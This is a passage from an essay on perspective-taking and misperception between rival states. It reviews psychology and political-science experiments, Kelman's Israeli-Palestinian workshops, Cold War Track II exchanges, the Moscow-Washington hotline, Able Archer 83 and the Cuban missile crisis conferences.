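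Taken together, the guessers beat chance on both issues, but only because of those who thought the issue was at least moderately dangerous themselves. These are the results for people who answered the questions about harm before those about emotion:

| Issue | Accurate guesses, people who shared the concern | Accurate guesses, people who did not | Random sets (of 500) that beat the people who did not |
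|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal immigration | 80% | 60% | 237 |
| Climate change | 86% | 59% | 105 |

On immigration, people who did not share the concern were about as accurate as a typical set of random answers. On climate change they beat most of the random sets, but the margin could easily be luck. Chance accuracy was high because the worried people's answers varied so much that many different guesses counted as accurate.

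When these participants missed, they usually missed by less than random answers did. Only 6 of the 500 random sets came closer on immigration, and only 1 on climate change. Landau-Wells concludes that the participants were making an effort but had the wrong picture of the people they were trying to understand.

People who shared the belief that an issue was dangerous had two or three times the odds of guessing accurately, even after Landau-Wells controlled for party and ideology, so political allegiance does not explain the gap. Participants who answered the questions about emotion first were no more accurate about the harms, although some scholars of international relations expect that a person who first grasps what a rival feels will then understand why it feels threatened.

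The people who shared the concern may have succeeded by reporting their own fears rather than through any special insight, since only random assignment had kept them out of the group they were describing. The subgroups were also small, because the 839 participants were spread over eight versions of the survey, about 105 in each. Everyone who guessed was told to think about other people, so the experiment compares their guesses with random answers and doesn't test whether the instruction helped.

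Still, the task was much easier than a government's. Nobody was trying to deceive the guessers, who were thinking about their own compatriots and could be right in many ways. As Landau-Wells points out, fewer guesses would be right about a single leader or a close group of advisers. The result is discouraging because governments most need to understand a rival's fear when they see no reason for it, as was the case for Acheson over Korea.

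### Does trying harder help?

In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), the psychologists Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley reported 25 experiments on whether people judge others more accurately when told to adopt the other person's perspective. The tasks included reading emotions from faces, telling real smiles from fake ones, detecting lies and predicting a spouse's preferences.

The researchers found no consistent sign that the instruction helped, although most people who heard about the tasks beforehand expected it to. If anything, accuracy fell slightly overall, while confidence sometimes rose. People relied less on their own point of view, but what they used instead was no more accurate. For a government, this could be worse than not trying, because officials who feel they have considered the rival's side may stop looking for evidence.

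Trying harder can sometimes make people more accurate. Abbe cites American research in which women judged other people's thoughts and feelings better than men did, but the difference disappeared when the researchers rewarded accuracy. Motivation can make people pay more attention to the evidence they have, but it can't supply missing evidence, and a rival's intentions are mostly hidden.

People who lack evidence about what someone thinks tend to project, assuming that the person thinks as they do, or to stereotype, assuming that the person thinks as members of his or her group supposedly do. Abbe's monograph reviews experiments on both, many of them comparing Americans with Chinese participants.

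In one such experiment, a "director" told students to move objects around a grid, some of which the director could not see, so an instruction could seem ambiguous to a student who forgot what was hidden from the director. Sixty-five per cent of the American students asked for clarification or moved the wrong object at some point, and they failed to take full account of the director's view in 24 per cent of trials. Only one Chinese student did either, and only once. But a similar experiment found much the same biases in British and Taiwanese adults, so these results don't justify concluding that Chinese officials understand Americans better than Americans understand them.

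Whether it helps to focus on differences or similarities seems to depend on what people are trying to guess. In one experiment that Abbe describes, people who had just looked for differences between pictures were better at describing where an object was from someone else's position. In another, American and British students overestimated how strongly Chinese students held collectivist values, and American adults guessed Chinese values more accurately after thinking about what they had in common with a Chinese student. People can work out from a photograph whether an object is on someone's left or right once they stop using their own viewpoint. But values aren't visible, so someone who sets aside their own when guessing a foreigner's may have only a stereotype left.

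Projection is risky because the other side may really be different. In a study of attitudes to the South China Sea, American adults said they would prefer both sides to reduce military activity, but generally thought Chinese citizens would prefer that only China escalate. Americans who felt similar to Chinese people tended to assume that Chinese people shared the American preference, much as Rapoport's third step recommends.

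### Perspective-taking between competitors

Participants in the accuracy experiments had little to gain or lose from the people they were thinking about, but when people are competing, perspective-taking can make them more selfish. In *When Perspective Taking Increases Taking*, Nicholas Epley, Eugene Caruso and Max Bazerman (2006) studied groups whose members claimed shares of a common resource. Compared with members who did not consider the others' thoughts, those who did said a smaller share would be fair for themselves but took a larger one. They expected the others to be greedy, so they acted first. The effect was weaker when the group was cooperating. In the stag-hunt game, expecting others to be greedy leads to a race.

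In an experiment that Abbe summarises, perspective-taking led students in China's Zhejiang province to send more money to a partner when the two were cooperating and less when they were competing. Those who were competing trusted their partner less because they thought the partner less benevolent. Jason Pierce and colleagues, whose work Abbe also reviews, found that taking a competitor's perspective made people more willing to lie to the competitor and to cheat in unrelated ways. They describe perspective-taking as amplifying whatever relationship already exists.

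Negotiators must cooperate to reach a deal but compete over how to divide the gains. In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2008) ran three studies comparing perspective-taking (working out what the other side is thinking) with empathy (sharing its feelings). Perspective-takers were better at finding deals that suited both sides when none had seemed possible at first, and they also gained more for themselves. Empathy helped less and sometimes cost the negotiator money.

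A negotiator who understands what the other side needs can offer a trade that benefits both, or can use the same knowledge to judge how far the other side can be pushed. A meta-analysis that Abbe cites suggests the second use is more dependable. Perspective-taking benefited the person doing it across a wide range of settings, but produced joint gains only when both parties saw the task as collaborative. In one experiment on negotiations between East Asians and North Americans, people who took the other culture's perspective claimed more for themselves without creating more for the pair to share.

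The experiment most relevant to arms rivalries gives a more hopeful result. Debra Gilin and colleagues had Canadian participants play several rounds of a simulated arms race against an "enemy" and told them to maximise their own gains. According to Abbe, individuals who took the other's perspective did better for themselves. Joint gains were larger and outcomes more peaceful in pairs where both did so, but outcomes were less peaceful in pairs with more empathy. These are associations, so people inclined to take another's perspective may also have differed in other ways. But they suggest that results depend on whether one side or both try to take the other's perspective.

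### Experiments on rival states

For *Perspective-Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024), the political scientists Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States in 2016. Respondents read about a confrontation in the South China Sea or around Hawaii. Some first considered how the other side saw the situation, and then all said how their own country should act.

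People in both the United States and China thought their own side was acting defensively and the other offensively. This citizen-level version of the security dilemma was stronger in China. Perspective-taking changed what people wanted their governments to do, but not always in a peaceful direction. According to Abbe, Americans who had considered China's view were more willing to answer a conciliatory Chinese move with one of their own, while Chinese respondents who had considered the American view became more inclined to escalate after a conciliatory American move.

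Kertzer and his colleagues propose that what people find when they imagine a rival's perspective depends on what they already believe about the rival. If respondents think the United States wants to contain China, a closer look at American motives gives them more reasons to be afraid. Perceived threats to a country's identity or goals make this more likely. Abbe says that Chinese respondents took de-escalation as a sign of weakness, and that perspective-taking strengthened their tendency to see American actions as displays of resolve. These two interpretations seem hard to reconcile if they apply to the same action, and, like the spiral and deterrence models, they would call for opposite responses.

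The experiment measured hostility and did not establish whether perspective-taking made anyone more accurate. Chinese respondents who became more suspicious could have become either more or less accurate about American policy, so escalation does not prove that they failed at the task.

*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint on Chinese opinion about the South China Sea, reports that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation, which seems to contradict these results. It uses replication data from surveys and experiments in China and the United States, probably those of Kertzer's team, because the designs are similar. If so, the respondents are the same people, and the disagreement must come from the analysis.

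Averaging could produce such a disagreement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that perspective-taking lowers support for escalation by 10 points among the 60 per cent of respondents who see the rival as a mild threat, and raises it by 8 points among the 40 per cent who see it as a grave one. Average support falls by 2.8 points (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8). One researcher could correctly report that perspective-taking reduces support for escalation, and another that it makes fearful people more hostile. The choice of outcome may matter too, because the backfire that Abbe describes appeared when the rival had made a conciliatory move, and an average over every kind of move could hide it.

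The preprint gives some support to this reading. Nationalism consistently predicted hawkish views, and more strongly among people who attributed hostile motives to the other side. The preprint also reports that little of perspective-taking's effect came from changing how people saw the security dilemma, so even where support for escalation fell, respondents may not have understood the rival's fears any better. If the preprint uses the same data as the 2024 study, it is not an independent replication, and the 2024 study remains the better guide to who becomes more hostile and when.

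Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested other ways of reducing the perception of threat. They surveyed Americans and Chinese in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, and prompted respondents to consider one of four things that theorists expect to ease a security dilemma: that states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, that the two economies depend on each other, that both countries have nuclear weapons, or that the dilemma is reciprocal, with each side frightening the other. None of the four easily reduced the sense of threat. The last is close to perspective-taking, but it gives people no new information about what the particular rival wants, which may be why it had so little effect.

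The results were milder when the subject was a treaty rather than a confrontation. Casler and Groves (2021), in *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, asked 4,788 Americans whether the United States should accept treaty requirements either to cut carbon emissions or to stop developing and producing tactical nuclear weapons. Before answering, a randomly selected group considered the treaty from the viewpoint of the leader of China or India.

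On average, asking people to consider a foreign leader's view made very little difference to their support for treaties. Casler and Groves found a larger increase among independents and moderate Republicans. They think this is because committed partisans hold firmer opinions and Democrats already tend to favour international agreements. People who described themselves as empathetic were also more likely to support treaties, but that correlation does not show that making someone consider a foreign leader's view would increase their support.

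Further tests by Casler and Groves suggested that perspective-taking worked mainly by making respondents feel more positively towards the other country. The researchers had expected it to work by showing people that both countries could gain. So in this study perspective-taking made some people more cooperative without making their strategic judgments more sophisticated. Whether that is good depends on whether the other country can be trusted to keep the treaty.

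It also matters whose perspective people take. In the two experiments in *Putting Threat into Perspective*, participants summarised speeches that Bill Clinton and Saddam Hussein gave during a crisis in the Gulf in September 1996. The researchers measured perceived threat by how much each summary portrayed the speaker as seeking power, a measure participants were unlikely to notice. Participants who took the perspective of a US military officer exaggerated the enemy's threat and played down their own side's more than those who took the perspective of a historian. Taking a mediator's perspective did not reduce the distortion. An official who imagines how a colleague in the defence ministry would see a rival may therefore see the rival in a worse light.

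### Asking instead of imagining

In the last of their 25 experiments, Eyal, Steffel and Epley found that participants became more accurate when they learned the other person's view through conversation, but not when they imagined it. Abbe draws the same conclusion for governments, arguing that they must combine perspective-taking with perspective-seeking, which means looking for information about a rival's interests and intentions, and stopping to think about information that doesn't fit. Abbe argues that governments should do this above all in competition, because competition makes mistakes more serious and people more biased.

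A US Army exercise shows the difference between perspective-taking and perspective-seeking. Until 2020, an Army course at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, trained personnel to think like an adversary, partly by having them write down four views: how we see ourselves, how we see them, how they see us and how they see themselves. An American officer can complete the first two from what Americans actually think. The last two are guesses about the adversary, which an officer can make just as confidently without knowing anything. Perspective-seeking begins when someone checks those guesses, for instance by reading what the adversary's officials write for one another, or by asking them.

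The best question to ask may be what the other side considers dangerous. Landau-Wells argues that anyone estimating a threat should concentrate on other people's beliefs about danger, since understanding their emotions added so little. In the data-centre example, learning that B was anxious would not have helped A much, but learning that B feared a switch to military work within days did help, because A could do something about that.

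Some of Abbe's other recommendations need no contact with the rival. Analysts can write down several explanations for something China has done before choosing one, or imagine that a plan has failed and work out why. Leaders can also slow decisions down. Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer found support for slowing down in four studies, including an experiment with time pressure and an analysis of texts by American Cold War foreign-policy officials. People thinking intuitively favoured retaliation and the deterrence model, whereas those thinking carefully tended towards diplomacy. The deterrence model is sometimes correct, but a hurried official may choose it before looking at the evidence.

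Perspective-seeking can fail because the other side lies, which isn't a risk when a government only imagines its rival's view. Governments may also disbelieve a true answer. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during a NATO operation in 1999, Washington said it had hit the building by accident because of outdated maps. Abbe notes that China's leaders and public found this implausible.

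A direct explanation may have worked better in 2020, when General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called General Li Zuocheng to dispel Chinese fears of an imminent American attack. Abbe thinks the call may have helped avert a crisis, though nobody can know what China would have done without it. Milley was explaining his own side's view, but he could address China's fear only because the Americans had already learned of it.

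### Do officials behave like survey respondents?

Most of this evidence comes from students and members of the public, who don't conduct foreign policy. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 162 experimental treatments given to both political elites and ordinary citizens, Kertzer concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. Where their opinions on foreign policy differ, much of the gap comes from the kinds of people who become elites rather than from what they have learned on the job.

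Foreign-policy elites can misread even their own public, which pollsters survey all the time. Kertzer and colleagues (2026) compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign-policy elites with surveys of 13,687 members of the public, covering 24 questions between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was, mainly because they stereotyped ordinary Americans rather than projecting their own views onto them. If elites hold a false stereotype of their own compatriots, they could well hold one of a rival's leaders.

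Working in groups may not correct officials' individual mistakes. In three large experiments, Kertzer and other colleagues found that groups were as prone as individuals to several biases that make people more hawkish, such as valuing a proposal less because an adversary made it. Groups with more varied members did no better. Power may make misperception worse, since Abbe cites research in which more powerful people were less able to see the perspectives of less powerful people.

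A China specialist may not respond to perspective-taking as a survey respondent does. The meta-analysis covers many kinds of treatment, and groups that respond similarly on average can still differ in particular cases. A specialist may read Chinese, have access to intelligence and have met the people whose perspective is being taken, whereas a respondent has only a few sentences on a screen. In the evidence from China and the United States, the effect depends on prior beliefs, so predicting it would require knowing what the officials involved already think of the rival. The surveys are better evidence that prior beliefs matter than they are of the effect's size or direction in any particular government.

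The 2024 study used responses from 2016, and American opinion of China became much more negative after that. Abbe suspects that Americans might now react to perspective-taking more as the Chinese respondents did. By 2026, 27 per cent of Americans viewed China favourably, up from 14 per cent in 2023, but 71 per cent still viewed it unfavourably.

### From one-sided tasks to two-sided exchanges

In the survey experiments on China and the United States, respondents imagined the rival's perspective and acted on what they had imagined. American and Chinese respondents had no chance to correct each other's misunderstandings. Role reversal adds that correction, so the poor results for accuracy are weak evidence against it. If anything, they support it, because conversation improved accuracy where imagination failed, as role reversal did in Johnson's experiment.

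The results for hostility are harder to dismiss. Correcting misperceptions removes fears of imaginary threats, but the same process can also confirm that a threat is real. If a Chinese delegate hears an American accept the statement "we want to keep China's army behind ours", the delegate has learned something true but has no reason to feel less threatened.

In Gilin's simulated arms race, outcomes were more peaceful when both members of a pair took the other's perspective, but the participants were Canadians playing against Canadians, with no history of hostility. A better test would pair Chinese and American participants. Some pairs would only imagine each other's position, while others would restate it until the other person agreed that the restatement was accurate. The researchers would then measure how well each person understood the other's position and what each wanted to do next.

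## How have rival states used structured exchanges?

Nobody has run that experiment on officials, so the evidence comes from real exchanges between adversaries, ranging from weekend workshops at universities to a direct line between two leaders. None of these exchanges had a comparison group, so it is easier to establish what the participants learned than whether the exchanges changed policy.

### Burton, Kelman and the problem-solving workshop

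John Burton, a former senior Australian diplomat, concluded from his experience during and after the Second World War that ordinary diplomatic talks did not get to the underlying causes of a serious conflict. At University College London he tried an alternative he called controlled communication, in which high-level representatives of the parties met in private to analyse their conflict, guided by a panel of political and social scientists.

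The first meeting brought together Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore while Indonesia was waging an undeclared war on Malaysia. *Analysis of Conflict Conference (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore)* (1966), George Mason University Libraries' archive record of a confidential report, dates the meeting to December 1965 and mentions a schedule of steps for each government to take. The war ended the following summer. By then the Indonesian army had pushed President Sukarno aside, which is a more likely cause than the academic meeting.

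Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist, joined Burton's panel for an exercise on Cyprus in November 1966. He then adapted the method for Israelis and Palestinians, beginning with a pilot workshop in a Harvard seminar in 1971, and went on to organise about eighty workshops and related events. *Pioneers in Peace Psychology* (Wessells, McKay and Roe, 2010) introduces a journal issue about his work, in which Kelman describes the procedure.

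A typical workshop had three to six people from each side and two to four facilitators. Each side first met the facilitators alone for four or five hours, and then everyone met for two and a half days. Kelman recruited members of parliament, former officers and diplomats, editors, and academics whom politicians listened to. He rarely invited serving officials.

The ground rules were meant to keep participants from performing for an audience. Nobody could attribute a remark to the person who made it, and spectators and tape recording were not allowed, although Kelman would have liked recordings for his research. Participants were to address each other instead of their own publics and to treat the conflict as a shared problem instead of arguing about blame, but they did not have to agree on anything.

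The Israeli and Palestinian participants also had equal standing in the room, despite their unequal power outside it. Israelis could not use the Palestinians' weakness as a reason to dismiss their concerns, and Palestinians could not dismiss Israeli fears on the grounds that they saw Israelis as oppressors. The facilitators offered no proposals of their own.

| Stage | What the participants do |
|---|---|
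| Information | Describe the mood and the range of opinion in their own community |
| Needs and fears | Say what a settlement would have to satisfy or allay; each side then summarises the other's needs, and the other corrects the summary |
| Joint ideas | Look for solutions that answer the needs and fears of both sides |
| Constraints | Explain what would stop their own society from accepting those solutions |
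| Ways round the constraints | Suggest steps that people, organisations or governments could take |

The second stage includes a looser form of role reversal than Rogers's. It happens once, not before every reply. Neither side has a formal veto over the other's summary, because the workshop moves on when the two sides understand each other as well as seems possible at that point. The subject also differs, because each side restates the other's needs and fears, which may be more flexible than the other's official position.

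Kelman discouraged proposals before this stage because he wanted them to meet the needs the participants had just described. He also put off discussing constraints because doing so too early would stifle new ideas. But he thought people learned a great deal from discussing them, since parties to a bitter conflict find it hard to believe that the other side has any constraints.

A workshop can also have each side argue the other's case without being corrected. Kaufman's manual for facilitators, *Toward Innovative Solutions*, describes a debate in which two sides, such as Israelis and Palestinians, first argue their own case and then switch. Before the second round, each team tells the other which important points it left out. Even so, participants usually present the other side's most extreme positions. Kaufman suggests that they may be less able to see the moderate arguments, or may find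 it politically useful to make the rival look extreme. This is a good reason to let the other side correct the result.

### Did the workshops change policy?

Kelman wanted to change the participants and, through them, their governments. He saw that these aims conflicted. Officials can act at once on what they learn, but they are too constrained to think freely. People with no connection to government don't have those constraints, but they have no one in government to tell. As a compromise, he invited influential people who held no office.

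The best evidence for this choice comes from a group that Kelman and Nadim Rouhana convened in 1990. Its members agreed to meet three times in a year. They spent most of the first two meetings repairing trust that the Gulf crisis and the Gulf War had damaged, and by the third, in August 1991, they were working on solutions together. Official Arab-Israeli talks opened in Madrid that autumn and continued in Washington. Four of the group's six Palestinian members joined the negotiating team. After Labor won the Israeli election a year later, several of the Israeli members took senior posts in the new government.

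This shows that workshop members could reach positions of influence, but they might have reached them anyway, since Kelman had chosen them for their influence. The Palestinian members joined the delegation in Washington, but the Oslo agreement of 1993 came out of a separate, secret channel in Norway. Kelman believed that his work, along with many similar efforts, had helped prepare for the agreement by training people to talk to the other side, spreading ideas and making negotiation more acceptable. He called this contribution modest but not insignificant, and admitted that he had no systematic evidence for it.

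The evidence that participants learned something is better. In the same journal issue, Kurt Spillmann and Nicole Kollars report interviews with eight Israelis and five Palestinians who had attended workshops from 1990 onwards. A Palestinian negotiator said he had learned to express Palestinian concerns in a way Israelis could understand. Some Palestinians came to accept that Israelis' fears for their safety were real, even though Israel had nuclear weapons.

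The most useful discovery was about the Palestinian refugees of 1948. One Israeli had thought that Israel had nothing to apologise for, because neighbouring states had attacked it. After hearing the Palestinian account, he thought Israel should apologise and accept a share of the responsibility. A Palestinian member said the Israelis changed their view when they heard that an apology was indispensable but would not require Israel to give up more land. When asked whether Palestinians could give up their claim to their former houses in Jaffa, she said they clung to it emotionally but knew rationally that they would have to let it go. Israelis would not have learned this from the official demand for a right of return.

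These are memories, which Kollars collected between 2002 and 2006 while studying the method under the auspices of Kelman's own programme. The participants admired Kelman and had given much time to the work, so they had reasons to think well of it. They also criticised it. Some Israelis said the workshops were preaching to the converted, and one doubted that the method could reach decision makers. Others thought it worked best before official negotiations began.

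A later group led by Kelman and Rouhana held fifteen full meetings between 1994 and 1999 and published three joint papers, on the principles of a final agreement, the refugees and the future relationship between the two peoples. One Israeli member was convinced that Ehud Barak had taken the wording of an early speech as prime minister from the paper on refugees, but never asked him. All the papers were available to negotiators in 2000, but the Camp David summit failed that summer, and the violence that followed undid much of the trust that earlier contacts had built.

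### Soviet and American citizens

Unofficial dialogue between experts or former officials, often called Track II, was already common between the superpowers when Burton began. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto warning that nuclear war could end the human race. Two years later, scientists from East and West met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, and the meetings have continued under that name.

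At the Pugwash meetings in the 1960s, American scientists argued that missile defences would leave both countries less safe. Each would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defence, creating a security dilemma. Many of their Soviet colleagues found this argument perverse, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected it when American officials put it to him in 1967. But five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited such defences.

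Gromyko and Hellman (1988), in *Breakthrough*, point out that Pugwash scientists discussed strategic defences before governments negotiated over them. The scientists may have influenced the governments, but both governments could have worked out for themselves that defences were expensive and easy to defeat. American officials had also made this case directly to Soviet leaders.

The Dartmouth Conferences, which the magazine editor Norman Cousins helped to start at Dartmouth College in 1960, included writers, business leaders and former officials as well as scientists. One conference was under way in Massachusetts when the Cuban missile crisis broke out in October 1962, and its members decided to continue. From the early 1980s, smaller task forces met between the main conferences so that the same people could return to a subject. Harold Saunders, a former American assistant secretary of state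 who helped lead the task force on regional conflicts, later joined the panel for Kelman's 1990 group. Participants told their governments what they had learned mainly in private conversations, so most claims about the conferences' effects depend on the participants' recollections.

*Breakthrough* came out of a longer exchange. In 1984 members of Beyond War, an American peace group, asked a committee of Soviet scientists whether the two groups could agree on principles for ending war. The Soviet scientists answered that statements of principle were easy and asked what action they could take. They planned a conference together and then decided to write a book. Editors discussed nearly every chapter with its author, revised it, translated it and discussed it again. In the last year Soviet and American editors and authors spent eight weeks together, and during one seventeen-day session in Moscow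 they had fifty-nine manuscripts in circulation, counting both languages. Presses in New York and Moscow printed the same text.

Writing a joint text serves some of the same purpose as role reversal, because neither side can publish a description of the other that the other rejects. Translation exposed differences that conversation in one language might have hidden. The editors found that Russian had no word for "constituency", while English had no equivalent for "mechanism" as the Soviet authors used it. Each side was tempted to see the other's missing word as a defect and its own as unimportant.

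But people can also produce a joint text by leaving things out. The editors avoided arguing about who started what in 1917, 1939 or 1962, and did not explicitly discuss either country's arms industry. They still disagreed about military power, wars of liberation and popular participation in government.

The book appeared when relations were already improving quickly under Mikhail Gorbachev, so it can't have caused the change. But its Soviet authors had unusual access. Gorbachev's science adviser chaired their committee, and Anatoly Gromyko was the son of the long-serving foreign minister. Martin Hellman, a participant and one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, later made the plausible but personal judgment that the committee had helped lay the foundation for Gorbachev's reforms before he took power.

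### Who comes, and what happens when they go home?

People who agree to join an exchange with a rival state are unlikely to be typical of their country. If they were conciliatory before they arrived, their conciliatory views afterwards are no evidence that the exchange worked. They may also mislead the other side. A moderate who says "we could live with that" may be speaking for a small minority, and a government that takes this for the rival's real position will misjudge the rival in a new way.

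Kelman's procedure deals with the second problem better than with the first. Participants describe the whole range of opinion at home, and later explain why their society might reject the ideas they have produced. Someone who wants peace can still accurately describe what hawks fear. Kelman also looked for people near the political centre, but he required them to be interested in a negotiated solution and willing to treat the other side as equals, which excluded the people most opposed to talks.

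Influence at home is harder to protect. Kelman warned that a group can become too friendly, because people who seem allied with the enemy lose credibility. He therefore wanted what he called an uneasy coalition, whose members would trust each other because they believed the other side wanted peace for its own reasons, rather than out of friendship.

Most of the Palestinians who worked with Kelman wanted to be sure that nobody would see them as rivals to the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). He visited its chairman, Yasser Arafat, in Beirut in 1980 partly to win approval for their attendance. In 1989, he held a symposium in public to comply with an Israeli law that restricted meetings with PLO members.

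These precautions did not always work. Kelman's team had arranged a conference of Egyptian and Israeli intellectuals in Italy for January 1979, but a few weeks before it, most of the Egyptians refused to come unless Palestinians took part. Politically active Palestinians regarded the Egyptian-Israeli agreement as a betrayal, so Kelman could not recruit any and had to cancel. Kaufman uses the last phase of his workshop to prepare participants for returning home, including planning their first steps there, which is easier while both sides are still together.

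The objection is therefore a strong one against claims that workshops make whole societies less hostile. It is weaker against using workshops to learn what a rival needs or fears, provided that governments treat the answers as reports from particular people and check them against other evidence.

### The Moscow-Washington hotline

Leaders who write to each other directly don't have to persuade anyone at home to listen to them. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had a reply to President Kennedy read out on Radio Moscow because diplomatic channels were too slow. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link for emergencies, which opened that August and carried written messages rather than telephone calls.

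Leaders kept using the Moscow-Washington hotline even though ordinary diplomatic channels were as fast or faster by the late 1960s, so speed, the usual explanation of its value, does not fully explain its use. Simon and Simon (2020), in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, argue that using the line also conveyed trust. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy could no longer rely on the existing channels because Khrushchev had lied about the missiles through them, and the two men had to rebuild enough trust to end the crisis. On this account, a leader who used the hotline in a later crisis was inviting the other to rebuild trust in the same way, with each acting until the crisis ended as if he could believe what the other wrote.

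Simon and Simon expect this to work only if both leaders think there is a crisis and their messages stay private. It should matter most when the leaders do not already trust each other.

Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson fitted this description in June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Jordan and Syria. In May, Kosygin had taken five days to answer a letter from Johnson, and had then threatened to assist the victims of any Israeli aggression. He did not answer Johnson's next letter. On the first day of the war, he instead opened the hotline and wrote that all great powers had a duty to stop the fighting. Johnson answered in almost the same words, and the two exchanged nineteen messages in six days.

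Some of these dealt with possible misreadings before they could do harm. When the American ship *Liberty* came under attack on 8 June, Johnson told Kosygin that the forces he was sending towards it were only going to investigate. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt and told Johnson so. When the Egyptian ambassador repeated Egypt's charge that the United States was fighting on Israel's side, Kosygin rejected it, saying that Johnson had personally assured him it was false. But he also said that Soviet intelligence had seen no unusual American activity, so Johnson's word was not his only evidence.

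The trust weakened when Israel kept fighting after a ceasefire. On 10 June Kosygin used the hotline to warn of a clash that could lead to catastrophe. Johnson ordered warships towards the fighting, but his messages to Kosygin stayed conciliatory and described the pressure he was putting on Israel. The war ended that day.

When Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, Leonid Brezhnev and President Nixon already trusted each other. They exchanged thirty messages that month, only eight of them over the hotline. Brezhnev first used the hotline on 23 October, after Israel had broken a ceasefire arranged by the superpowers. Nixon's replies seemed to reassure him, and the two leaders went back to other channels.

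The worst misreading of the crisis came within a day. Brezhnev proposed sending a joint Soviet-American force to the Middle East, or a Soviet one if Washington declined. According to Simon and Simon, he expected Nixon to read this in light of their friendship. The Americans took it as a threat and raised the alert level of their forces worldwide. Brezhnev waited eight hours for a reply, and then Nixon described the contents of Brezhnev's letter at a press conference. On the night of 26 October, Brezhnev used the hotline again to ask Nixon to keep his promises and to say that the alert had surprised him. Nixon replied twice within hours, the second time reporting that supplies had reached the surrounded Egyptian army.

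These exchanges show that the two leaders wrote differently on the hotline, but not that the hotline settled either crisis. Simon and Simon chose two crises that ended well, relied mostly on Western documents for evidence of Soviet behaviour, and accept that deterrence and control over allies also mattered. Leaders who had already decided to avoid a war might have used the hotline for that reason. The choice of channel is also a weak signal by itself. A leader would risk something by using the hotline only if being caught lying there would make the other side distrust later messages on it.

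### Able Archer 83

A hotline doesn't help if one side doesn't know that the other is alarmed. In November 1983 NATO held a command-post exercise called Able Archer 83, in which headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) describes the exercise's fictional scenario, in which clients of the superpowers went to war in Yemen, Syria and Iran and gradually drew in their patrons, and then Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway fell to a Soviet offensive.

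Some historians believe Soviet leaders thought the exercise, Able Archer 83, was cover for a real attack. Jones (2008), in *Operation RYAN, Able Archer 83, and Miscalculation*, calls the episode a dangerous nuclear confrontation. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *ABLE ARCHER at 35* (2018) reports that Soviet crews moved nuclear weapons to the units that would fire them, commanders grounded all flights except intelligence missions, and aircraft in Poland and East Germany stood armed and fuelled for take-off. The chief of the general staff, Nikolai Ogarkov, went to an underground bunker.

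Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, rejects this account. According to the war-scare version, Project RYaN, a Soviet intelligence effort to detect preparations for a surprise attack, was an important source of the leaders' fears. Miles found that RYaN was nowhere near operational in November 1983, and that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, watched the exercise calmly.

The two accounts rest partly on different kinds of evidence. A frightened government would arm its aircraft, but a confident one might also do so as a precaution while its rival practised for nuclear war. Miles's finding about RYaN removes the main route by which a false alarm was supposed to have reached the leadership, though some leaders may still have been afraid for other reasons. The alert measures do not establish what the leaders believed, and Miles gives good reasons to doubt that they expected an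 attack, so the claim that the world came close to nuclear war goes beyond the evidence.

NATO could not have known at the time whether Soviet commanders were frightened. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* credits an American lieutenant general, Leonard Perroots, with possibly preventing an accidental war by not responding when he learned of the Soviet alert. A matching American alert would have confirmed any fears Soviet commanders had, and if they were calm, he lost nothing by waiting. Waiting would have been a mistake only if the Soviet Union had been preparing to attack.

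Neither leader had declared a crisis, so the conditions that Simon and Simon set for the hotline were not met. A confidence-building measure, meaning an agreed step that makes a rival's conduct easier to interpret without limiting its forces, would have been more suitable. European states had promised in 1975 to announce large military manoeuvres in advance, but the promise covered only exercises with more than 25,000 troops, and a command-post exercise moves very few. NATO would have given up some secrecy by explaining beforehand what the staffs would rehearse and how the exercise would end, but the explanation might have given a Soviet analyst something to compare with what he saw.

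### Reconstructing the missile crisis

Former enemies have sometimes reviewed a crisis together and compared what each had believed. The political scientist James Blight and his colleagues organised a series of conferences on the Cuban missile crisis. They brought former officials together with scholars and declassified documents, so that the scholars could question the officials' memories and the officials could explain what the documents left out.

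Americans met alone in Florida in March 1987 to discuss the Cuban missile crisis. Three Soviet participants joined them in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that October, including Fyodor Burlatsky, who also wrote a chapter of *Breakthrough*. Cubans took part in Moscow in 1989, and Fidel Castro attended in Havana in 1992. Kelman had found that his workshops went best with only two parties, but the American and Soviet accounts of the crisis were incomplete without the Cubans.

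The largest misperception concerned intentions. Soviet and Cuban participants said they had expected an American invasion of Cuba in 1962, and that the missiles were partly meant to prevent it. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, replied in Moscow that the administration had not intended to invade. But he granted that if he had been a Cuban leader, he might have expected an invasion too, after the failed Bay of Pigs landing in 1961 and the covert operations that followed. In Rapoport's terms, McNamara had found the region of validity of the Cuban view. Historians still disagree about how much Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba and how much he wanted to catch up in missiles, and Soviet participants had an obvious reason to prefer the first explanation.

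When a Soviet missile shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Cuba on 27 October 1962, officials in Washington wrongly assumed that Moscow had decided to escalate. Soviet participants explained that officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's permission. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's example, Sparta makes the same mistake about Athens.

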